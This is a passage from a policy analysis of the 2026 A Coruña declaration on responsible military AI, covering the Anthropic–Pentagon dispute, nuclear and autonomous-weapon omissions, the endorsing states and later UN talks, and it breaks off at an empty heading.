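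Not all experts have a commercial interest, however. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI experts from diverse fields must take a direct part in regulating AI-powered weapons. University researchers can supply much of the general knowledge but not the details of a particular product, and many of them depend on company money or computers. It therefore seems sensible for states to require evidence from companies but leave the drafting to people who do not sell anything.

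### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

States can also capture companies. A dispute that became public within weeks of the summit shows that the declaration does little to settle disagreements between a government and a supplier.

Chatham House estimates that the Pentagon's contracts with the biggest technology companies were worth 53 billion dollars between 2018 and 2022. By 2025, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each agreed to provide AI to the US military. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

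On 27 February, 22 days after the summit closed, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally uses for suppliers it suspects of links to a foreign adversary. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic went to court in March. In early rulings, a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

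The government argued that elected officials and the law, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier who may object during an operation. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Had the United States endorsed the declaration, the Pentagon could have cited paragraph 10, on the responsibility of states, and Anthropic could have cited paragraph 15, on keeping systems to their tested uses. The declaration has no rule for deciding which view prevails, and it does not cover domestic surveillance. Paragraph 26 also assumes that governments will bring principles to industry, but here the company wanted the stricter limits.

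Plummer, of the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the episode exposed a "policy vacuum" in the United States over how armed forces may use AI. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* described it as the reverse of regulatory capture, with the state capturing firms whose technology has become critical. Bego (2026) argues more broadly that the growing ties between AI companies and defence ministries can strengthen a country's capabilities but also risk creating a "tech-military complex" that increases distrust between states.

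Plummer's diagnosis is the most useful for other governments. If a law or published policy had settled when a weapon needs human approval, the two sides would have had much less to negotiate. A company's own restrictions are a poor substitute for such a rule, because the company can change them when it likes. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the peace organisation PAX, concludes that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. Anthropic's refusal is an exception, at least on two points, but the Pentagon could turn to a competitor the same day.

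## What the declaration leaves out

The A Coruña declaration rules out no uses of AI, whereas Anthropic had tried to rule out two uses of its models altogether. The declaration bans no weapon, sets no limit on autonomous weapons and does not mention nuclear weapons. The two earlier REAIM texts contained no bans either, but the 2024 Blueprint did cover nuclear weapons, so the new declaration is weaker on that subject.

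### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The table compares REAIM's Call to Action from The Hague, Blueprint from Seoul and declaration from A Coruña. Paragraph numbers are in brackets.

| Subject | 2023 Call to Action | 2024 Blueprint | 2026 declaration | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | People remain responsible (6) | Never transferable to machines (9) | Also covers omissions and accountability gaps (10) | Kept, extended |
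| Human rights law | – | Named (7) | Named (8) | Kept |
| Legal review | – | Encourage (11) | Conduct (16) | Strengthened |
| Testing | Adoption without it may cause harm (8) | Discuss (10) | Promote, and build into procurement (15) | Strengthened |
| Audit trails, incident reports | – | Outputs should be traceable (9) | Maintain (18) | Added |
| National focal point | – | – | Encourage (21) | Added |
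| Crisis communication | – | – | Consider (23) | Added |
| AGI and superintelligence | – | – | Anticipate (11) | Added |
| Human control over force | Human oversight of AI (12) | Judgement and control over the use of force (9) | Judgement, in decision support (12) | Weakened |
| Data | Lawful collection, use and deletion (10) | Discuss data governance (17) | Protect data from theft and tampering (17) | Narrowed |
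| National strategies | Invite states to write them (19) | Stress their importance (8) | Share policies (23) | Weakened |
| Continued global dialogue | Committed (17) | Commit (20) | Future hosts to build links with industry (28) | Weakened |
| UN Charter | – | Named (7) | – | Dropped |
| Arms races, lower threshold for conflict | – | Named as risks (3) | – | Dropped |
| Nuclear weapons | – | Human control (5) | – | Dropped |
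| Room for innovation | Late adoption may be a disadvantage (8) | Research can continue unhampered (12) | – | Dropped |

Most of the declaration's additions are procedural. RSIS (2025) identified three points in the Blueprint as potentially important for later norms: human control over nuclear weapons, legal review, and data governance. The declaration strengthened only legal review.

In Seoul in 2024, supporters agreed that appropriate human involvement includes measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". Paragraph 12 of the declaration keeps human judgement but ties it to decision support software, and its sentence on appropriate involvement doesn't mention force. A government can still apply the paragraph to weapons as well, but the wording supports that reading less clearly than the Seoul wording did.

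The declaration also drops most of what the Blueprint said about how wars start. It no longer mentions the UN Charter, which limits when states may use force at all and still binds every endorser. It still lists escalation as a risk in paragraph 1, but omits arms races and a lower threshold for conflict. A government that can attack with drones may attack more readily because it risks few of its own soldiers. Training, testing and audit trails would not prevent that, because an army could use all of them in a war it should not have started.

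The declaration drops some earlier reassurances for the armed forces. It leaves out the 2023 text's warning that failing to adopt AI in time may put a force at a disadvantage, and the 2024 text's promise that responsible practices need not hamper research. The drafters seem to have cut general statements of every kind to make room for practical steps, which may explain some of the omissions better than any political objection.

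### The Commission's five recommendations

Five months before the summit, the Global Commission (GC REAIM) gave the drafters proposals more ambitious than the declaration. It set out five core recommendations and three guiding principles, on compliance with international law, structured development and testing, and support for the people who use AI. RSIS found that the declaration generally incorporated the principles but included only two of the recommendations.

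| Core recommendation | RSIS's finding | Closest text in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Reflected | Paragraphs 8 to 10 |
| Agree, "at a legally binding level", that people keep control of the decision to authorise nuclear use | Missing | None |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, based on training and rigorous testing | Reflected | Paragraphs 10, 12 to 16 and 18 to 21 |
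| Establish a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society | Missing | Paragraph 28, on future hosts |
| Develop a central expert network | Missing | Paragraph 24, on regional centres, hubs and directories |

RSIS's count is broadly right, though RSIS gave the declaration too much credit on the law and slightly too little on the network. The Commission wanted states to translate legal and ethical principles in enough detail to "delineate unlawful uses of AI". Paragraphs 8 to 10 repeat that the law applies and that people answer for their decisions, but they don't identify any unlawful uses. The declaration follows the recommendation on national policies more closely than RSIS's list of paragraphs suggests, because the list omits paragraph 13, on training, which the Commission had made part of that recommendation.

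The Commission's network would have had a hub to coordinate it, maintain trusted collections of knowledge and watch for new developments. Paragraph 24 includes several parts of such a network, including "knowledge-sharing hubs", but gives no one the job of connecting them. A ministry in Ghana might find a good regional centre and never learn that one in Chile had already tested the same product.

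The declaration does not include the permanent dialogue that the Commission proposed. The dialogue would start as a yearly REAIM meeting, which could later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN system, with working groups on particular subjects. So far REAIM summits have been less frequent, with about 19 months between the first and second and 17 between the second and third. RSIS attributes the absence of both the dialogue and the network to the cost of running new bodies. That is plausible, since even a small secretariat needs staff and a budget every year, whereas a summit needs one willing host. But relying on summits means each host has to rebuild support. RSIS (2026) wrote in July that Kenya's main task before the next summit was to build consensus, more than to organise the event.

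In paragraph 4, the endorsers take note of the Commission's report. HCSS (2026), which runs the Commission's secretariat, called this a demonstration of its "direct contribution" to policy. The report did contribute, especially on responsibility by design. The endorsers singled out responsibility by design, risk-based governance and oversight, but did not mention the nuclear recommendation.

In paragraph 1, the endorsers say that military AI can improve the protection of civilians, but they also leave out the Commission's reservations about this claim. The Commission accepted that such improvement was possible, for instance by finding safe routes for aid, but it reported little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. It also cited repeated failures to meet the requirements of humanitarian law in practice.

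### Nuclear weapons

In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, supporters called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the sentence beyond the final order to the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the analysts who interpret the data, and the advisers who tell a president what is happening.

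A false alarm in 1983 shows why that matters. On 26 September, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported it as such. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. If software had passed the warning straight to the leadership as confirmed, a human would still have decided whether to fire back, but on false information.

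Texts that sound alike therefore protect different things.

| Text | What people must control | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, September 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | More than 60 states, four of them nuclear-armed |
| China–US affirmation, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | China and the United States |
| Commission report, September 2025 | The decision to authorise use | An expert body, not states |
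| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The entire command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Not covered | – |

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the broadest of these and uses the strongest verb: it "demands" human control and oversight, although it is not legally binding. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which their systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously. Its preamble refers to shortened response times and misleading outputs from AI. RSIS added in January 2026 that little data exists for training or checking AI in nuclear systems. An attack-warning system, unlike a vehicle recogniser, cannot be trained on thousands of real examples of what it must detect.

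The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. All nine nuclear-armed states withheld their support. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, they gave several reasons:

- France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could have for these systems. China's reasoning was similar.
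- Russia considered it premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- Pakistan argued that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose.

None of these is an argument for letting a machine decide. The Commission counted China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as already committed in some form to human control of nuclear decisions. The governments disagree about how much of the process before the final order humans must control, and about whether countries without nuclear weapons should have a say in it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists this divide, rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the resolution can achieve.

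RSIS gives the same explanation for the omission in A Coruña, that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, but this is only part of the answer. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists three such states, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, as endorsers, and all three had accepted the nuclear sentence in the Blueprint. SIPRI points out that the sentence's wording came from a paper by the British, French and American governments, so those governments are unlikely to have found it unacceptable 17 months later.

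The drafters may have left out nuclear weapons because they feared a negotiation over them. The vote on resolution 80/23 took place nine weeks before the summit closed. States that had just voted for broader wording could have asked for it again in Spain, and the nuclear-armed states would have refused. This is an inference, but there is a precedent. The United States included a sentence on the subject in its Political Declaration in February 2023, then removed it before launching the text internationally that November. According to SIPRI, consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

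The omission of the Commission's nuclear recommendation is very unlikely to be an oversight. Spain, the host, knew about the recommendation because its defence and foreign ministries had commented on drafts of the Commission's report. A shortage of space doesn't explain the omission either, since the declaration mentions superintelligence.

Nuclear decisions concern more of the declaration's 45 endorsers than the three that have nuclear weapons, though defenders of the omission could argue that the declaration is about steps all 45 can take. Most experts believe that the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, and an American early-warning radar stands in Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. All six countries endorsed the declaration, and a sentence on "informing" nuclear decisions would be relevant to any of them that helps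 to operate such systems.

The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons still applies to the states that endorsed it, and paragraph 26 of the declaration asks governments to publicise the Blueprint. But a state that endorsed only the 2026 text has not agreed to anything about nuclear weapons.

The Commission's proposal was less clear than its heading, because it called for agreement "at a legally binding level" but accepted national policy declarations as one way of getting there. Such declarations can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it had intended to commit itself. But most policy statements do not show such an intention, and a later government can revise them. Michael Horowitz, one of the commissioners, stressed the need for a binding instrument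 when GC REAIM presented the report at the UN.

### Autonomous weapons and the argument over a treaty

The lack of limits on autonomous weapons goes back to how the Netherlands set up REAIM. The Government of the Netherlands (2022) wrote in its call for proposals for the first summit that concerns about these weapons belonged in "the appropriate fora" and that the summit would deal with the broader topic. Yet the summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). After three summits, the REAIM texts still do not call for such a treaty.

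Separating the subjects means that the main forum for the same software can change with its use. Vehicle-recognition software that sends its results to an operator falls under REAIM's recommendations on decision support. If an engineer connects it to a drone that fires by itself, the experts on autonomous weapons become the main forum for it. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions. The experts' mandate was due to end in 2026, so governments had to decide in November what would follow.

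People who want a treaty oppose some weapons even if those weapons work perfectly. Stop Killer Robots uses "digital dehumanisation" to describe machines treating people as data when force is used against them. For example, a drone might kill every man of a certain age carrying a rifle-shaped object in a given area. Better testing would make it match that profile more accurately, but nobody would have considered whether each particular man should die. The declaration's procedures can't answer this objection because they all concern how well a system works and who is accountable for it.

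Denise Garcia, who called in A Coruña for binding rules, also wrote about technical failure in *The Weapon That Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022), with Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. The title refers to an experiment in which changes too small for a person to notice made an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. A person checking the picture would see the mistake at once, but an autonomous weapon acts without that check.

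A treaty would also address competition between militaries. Two rival armies may both prefer that people approve each side's strikes, but each fears being slower if it keeps that rule and the other drops it. A voluntary text does little to reduce that fear. A treaty would give both sides the same legal duty and some grounds for complaint if the other broke it, though compliance would be hard to verify for the same reasons that published policies are.

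Supporters have encouraging precedents. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them on a large scale. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

Sceptics reply that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, and that governments which ignore it would probably ignore a new treaty too. A ban would also be hard to define. If it covered all weapons that select their own targets, it would include the guns that protect ships from missiles, so negotiators would need exceptions, each of which could cause a dispute. Treaties can also fail when states feel threatened. In 2025 five European countries gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, including Finland, which endorsed the A Coruña declaration.

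The most powerful states may also refuse to join. In late 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution that did little more than arrange informal talks on military AI, explaining that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. The American delegation feared a path towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

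The strike on the school in Minab is the best argument for practical steps. People had approved the target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied, but an up-to-date target record might have prevented the strike. Most military AI also leaves such decisions to people, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

This is a reason to take the practical steps, but states can take them and still negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots asked for action on other military AI "alongside" legal rules, and Garcia helped to draft the Commission's report, which makes many practical recommendations. A state can require audit trails and also support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The case for relying on existing law is weakest for those weapons, because states disagree about how much human control it requires, and better record-keeping will not settle that disagreement.

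The declaration could have set limits even though it is non-binding. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 other states later made the same promise. That commitment is political, but it rules out a specific act. The endorsers in A Coruña could have agreed, for example, not to field autonomous weapons that target people. Some governments would probably then have declined to endorse the declaration, perhaps including those whose forces most need such a limit.

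### The human rights criticism

Human rights groups have objected to REAIM since the first summit. Nine organisations signed ECNL's *Open letter* (2023), which called on the Dutch government to stop developing military AI immediately and to focus on the harm to marginalised communities instead of innovation. In 2026, the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International criticised the UN's talks on military AI on human rights grounds. Those talks are a separate process, so the criticism applies to the declaration only in part.

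The declaration does include human rights law. Paragraph 8 names it alongside humanitarian law, as the Blueprint did and the 2023 Call to Action did not. This matters because armed forces also guard borders, fight organised crime and help the police. GC REAIM included such operations in its account of military activity and warned that a system called "military AI" may still be used outside armed conflict. Humanitarian law largely does not apply there, and human rights law provides the main protection.

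The criticism applies much more strongly to the practical measures, since paragraphs 13 to 28 never refer to human rights. Under paragraph 14, risk assessments cover "legal, humanitarian and operational" risks, so a ministry could include privacy or discrimination as legal risks, but it could also leave them out. The endorsers treat "unintended biases" in paragraph 11 as a technical challenge. The Commission was more specific about who might be harmed, saying that systems trained on unrepresentative data may reproduce racial or gender discrimination and leave some groups with less protection in war.

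The declaration is weaker on privacy than both of its predecessors. If an army scanned the faces of everyone who passed a checkpoint and kept the pictures for 20 years, paragraph 17 would have it protect the database from hackers. The paragraph doesn't address whether the army should have collected the pictures, how long it may keep them or whether it may pass them to the police. The 2023 Call to Action affirmed that data should be collected, used, shared and deleted in ways consistent with the law, and the Blueprint still listed deletion and data protection as subjects for discussion.

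The declaration also does little to address freedom of expression. It does not mention AI in information operations, which the Blueprint named among the uses that deserve particular attention. An army could use language models to flood a country's social media with posts from invented witnesses to a massacre that never took place. An officer looking for guidance on this in A Coruña's recommendations would find only the general duty to obey the law.

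## Which states endorsed, which declined, and what later talks decided

Although the A Coruña declaration bans nothing, few governments outside Europe and US alliances have endorsed it. Governments that stayed out have criticised the idea of "responsible" military AI, some because they fear limits and others because they want firmer ones. They mostly explained their positions at the UN, where talks on the same ideas continued after the summit.

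### Endorsers by region and military weight

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 31 European states among the 45 endorsers, counting Armenia, Cyprus, Georgia and Türkiye as European.

| Region | Number | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, NATO members | 23 | Albania, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
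| Europe, others | 8 | Armenia, Austria, Cyprus, Georgia, Ireland, Malta, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Asia and the Pacific | 6 | Australia, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Africa | 4 | Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal |
| Americas | 4 | Canada, Chile, Ecuador, Panama |

At least 28 of the 45 are military allies of the United States: the 23 European members of NATO, Canada, Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. Morocco is the only Arab state on the list.

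Eight of the 15 largest military spenders in 2024, by SIPRI's estimates, have endorsed the declaration: Germany, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, France, Japan, South Korea, Italy and Australia. Together they spent less than half as much as the United States. The seven that have not endorsed it are the United States, China, Russia, India, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Poland, and the first three account for more than half of world military spending. Spending is only a rough guide to military AI, though. Ukraine, for example, probably has more recent experience of using AI-guided drones in battle than any other endorser.

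The Reuters story in Dawn named only China and the United States among the attendees that declined. Other large military powers are missing from the Spanish list, including India, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Brazil, Indonesia and Egypt, but the list does not show whether they attended and declined or did not attend. Seven NATO members besides the United States are also missing: Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Some of the absent governments may need more time to decide. Ten states joined the list after the summit closed, perhaps because their delegates needed approval from home.

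### The United States

The Reuters story gives no American reason for staying out. The nearest official statement came three months earlier, on 6 November 2025, when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted on the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegation said that innovation would suffer if governments tried to settle AI's future through the UN, and called such attempts "a gross violation of national sovereignty". It also described the United States as the "gold standard" for the use of AI, including in the armed forces.

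In 2024, before President Trump returned to office, the United States voted for a similar resolution, and only North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against.

The argument about sovereignty does not fully explain what happened in A Coruña, because REAIM is not a UN process and the US delegation said in the same speech that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". Its objection to any reference to human rights law in this context is a better explanation, since paragraph 8 of the declaration names that law. But the paragraph covers only "applicable" law, and the previous administration had accepted a reference to human rights law in the 2024 Blueprint. Just Security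 noted that the United States was less supportive of REAIM than before but had not rejected it in the way it rejected a UN role. A later administration, or even this one, could therefore return to the summits without contradicting much of what the United States has said.

### China

China's delegation in A Coruña included officials from its foreign ministry and was led by Li Chijiang, deputy head of the ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the ministry's account of what he said. Li urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage", comply with humanitarian law and ensure that relevant weapon systems always remain under human control. China would continue to bring AI into its own forces, he said, but would stay out of an arms race and be open about its policy. (Its reply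 to the UN in 2025 had not named a single system.)

Most of this is compatible with the declaration, and the call for human control of weapons goes further than paragraph 12. The ministry's account contains no reason for declining. The closest hint is Li's support for the UN and for rules "based on broad consensus", since REAIM is outside the UN and most endorsers are American allies. China's conduct at the UN fits that preference. It voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI, and Just Security reports that China also supports a new UN process and, publicly, a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice about anything that would limit its present military advantages.

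### Russia

The organisers did not invite Russia to the REAIM summits because of its invasion of Ukraine. At the UN in November 2025, the Russian delegation said the Dutch and Korean resolution promoted an "exclusively Western approach". It objected that the resolution required AI to be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, criteria that it said do not exist in humanitarian law. It also argued that AI in weapons could make errors less likely and that exaggerating the risks was therefore unacceptable. In Geneva in June 2026, Russia called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else, according to Just Security.

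Russia's exclusion gives it a fair complaint about REAIM, which cannot claim to be universal while it leaves out a major military power. But Russia also voted against both resolutions at the UN, where it was not excluded, so exclusion is unlikely to be the main reason for its opposition. At the UN it opposed references to human rights law and the participation of companies, academics and civil society. REAIM depends heavily on such participation, so an invitation to the summits would not have removed that disagreement.

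### Other governments' objections

Several governments not on the list of endorsers had explained their votes on the same UN resolution before the declaration existed. Many of their objections also apply to the declaration.

- **Mexico** voted for the resolution but disliked the phrase "responsible use", because UN members had never agreed on what it meant. It complained about talks among small groups of like-minded countries and about resistance to clear references to human control.
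- **Egypt** also voted in favour and wanted stronger wording on human control. It warned against treating the opportunities of military AI as equal to the risks.
- **India** voted in favour but does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.
- **Iran** abstained. It considered the idea of responsible use ambiguous and restrictive, and feared that a few countries would monopolise the technology.

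A redraft could not easily meet every state's objections. Leaving out human rights law might please India and the United States, but it would not address Mexico's complaint. Firmer wording on human control would address the objections of Mexico and Egypt, but would probably make some current endorsers reconsider.

### What observers think happened

Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to endorse joint texts. They were explaining the caution of other countries, not the American decision. The list of endorsers only partly supports their explanation. The tension did not stop most NATO members from endorsing a text that the United States had declined. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are not on the list, and they may have wanted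 to avoid a public disagreement with the United States. But Finland, Norway and Romania have similar worries about Russia and endorsed the text.

Geopolitechs also summarises an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. According to Jin, the United States wanted to protect its technological lead and remain vague about how it would use autonomous weapons, while China doubted the vague principles and feared that they would entrench Western dominance while it was still catching up. Jin argued that both governments saw that the rules would be hard to verify and considered the declaration too weak to be worth endorsing.

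Jin's article may reflect views that are common among Chinese officials, but it is not an official explanation. Its account of American motives is partly inaccurate, because it refers to binding rules and the declaration has none. The two Chinese motives are in some tension, since a text too weak to matter would do little to hold China back. A government could still believe both if it thought the declaration harmless for now but expected it to lead to stricter rules.

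### The prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether a person must approve every strike. The numbers show how good each result is for each state, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

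| | B requires approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires approval** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A drops approval** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B requires approval, A does better by dropping its own requirement, because its forces are then faster than B's (4 instead of 3). If B drops approval, A also does better by dropping it, because its forces would otherwise be slower (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both drop approval and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to keep it and get 3. A promise to keep approval does not solve the problem, because each state still gains by breaking it.

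Rivals can sometimes escape the dilemma if they face the same choice again and again. Assume that each state requires approval until it finds out that the other has stopped, and then drops it for good. Let *w* be the value a state places on next month compared with this month, and *k* the number of months before the other side notices cheating. With the numbers in the table, keeping approval pays if:

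*w*ᵏ ≥ (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5

If the other side notices within a month, *w* needs to be only 0.5. If it takes a year, *w* has to be about 0.94, so each state must care almost as much about next month as about this one. A government that fears losing a war by the summer will not be so patient. Detection could take a long time, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a drone's software still waits for human approval. Slow detection therefore makes cooperation on AI much harder than it appears from the single-round table.

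The comparison fails for much of what the declaration recommends, because testing and training can make a force more effective as well as more responsible. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, for example, crews better prepared for the air defence system's mistakes might have saved three allied airmen without helping Iraq. Suppose neither state tests its systems and each gets a payoff of 1. A state that starts testing gains 2 because its own weapons fail less often, and its rival gains 1 because faulty drones are less likely to start a fight that neither wants. Each state therefore does better by testing, whatever the other does, and if both test, each gets 4. They can do this without a treaty or a promise if they have the money and a competent test range.

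Time pressure can bring back part of the dilemma. An army at war may send an untested drone to the front this month because it expects the enemy to do the same, even if six months of tests would have produced a better weapon. Audit trails and legal reviews also cost money and do less than testing to help a force win. But these drawbacks are small compared with the disadvantage of waiting for human approval in a fast battle, the case that Brekelmans's comparison fits best.

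The dilemma therefore explains the declaration's lack of firm limits better than it explains why states declined to endorse it. Ukraine endorsed the text while fighting Russia, South Korea did so despite having a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour to the north, and Pakistan did so although India did not. Brekelmans thought restraint was possible despite the dilemma. He said fast progress by Russia and China made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

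### The UN exchanges in June 2026

The resolution that the United States opposed in 2025 provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva, after which UN officials would write a factual summary for the First Committee, as UNODA explains. UN Transcripts puts the estimated extra cost at about $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents. Russia objected that governments could discuss the subject at the UN Disarmament Commission at no cost.

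The talks took place on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants agreed on none of them, and Russia adamantly opposed binding measures. Many participants also insisted that people must make decisions on nuclear weapons, a subject the declaration leaves out.

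States agreed more on where to talk next. According to Just Security, most wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a temporary UN body that any member state can join. Several thought it should focus on specific subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. The declaration already covers both, so a working group could take the declaration's recommendations to governments that have never attended a REAIM summit.

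The voting rule may matter as much as the choice of forum. A working group that decides by majority can finish a text without the major military powers, but they may then ignore it. If the group needs consensus, any government can block the result. Just Security suggests that having that veto might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part. Russia proposed the Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus, but earlier in the year the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda, which left it able to meet only informally.

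South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly. That autumn the UN adopted the Dutch and Korean resolution for the third year running, according to the Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The announcement came in early November, so it probably refers to the vote in the First Committee, which the full General Assembly usually confirms in December. It lists a "structured dialogue" among its key terms, which suggests that states will continue their talks in a more organised form. It also describes the resolution as the UN's only one on military AI, but there is also a 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

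### The decision on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons have moved further towards a legal text. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In the autumn, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

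The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do with the September text. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

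The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November and ended with a compromise. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the agreement. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of the three could have blocked it.

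Press reports of the decision differ in emphasis. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters headline that The Express Tribune also carried, stresses the aim of regulating the weapons, while the Associated Press stressed the lack of a firm commitment. Both are accurate. The experts' previous mandate, as quoted by Automated Decision Research, was to "further consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. "Elaborate" is stronger because in UN practice it usually means drafting the instrument itself. In 2019, for example, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention from the start, whereas the decision of 21 November, like the 2023 mandate, leaves the legal force of the result open.

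Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. On balance, the outcome is a modest step forward because states now have a draft, a deadline and a stronger verb, though opponents can still use their veto until the last day.

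Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, had also endorsed the A Coruña declaration, so they evidently do not regard it as a substitute for a treaty. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on Spain's list of endorsing states, but they want rules on autonomous weapons, so a dislike of limits alone cannot explain their absence.

| Forum | United States | China | Russia |
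|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted against | Voted for | Voted against |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| UN exchanges, June 2026 | Stayed away | Supported a new UN process | Opposed binding measures |
| Review conference on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Opposed binding measures | Publicly in favour of a binding instrument | Opposed binding measures |

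### The understanding between Trump and Xi

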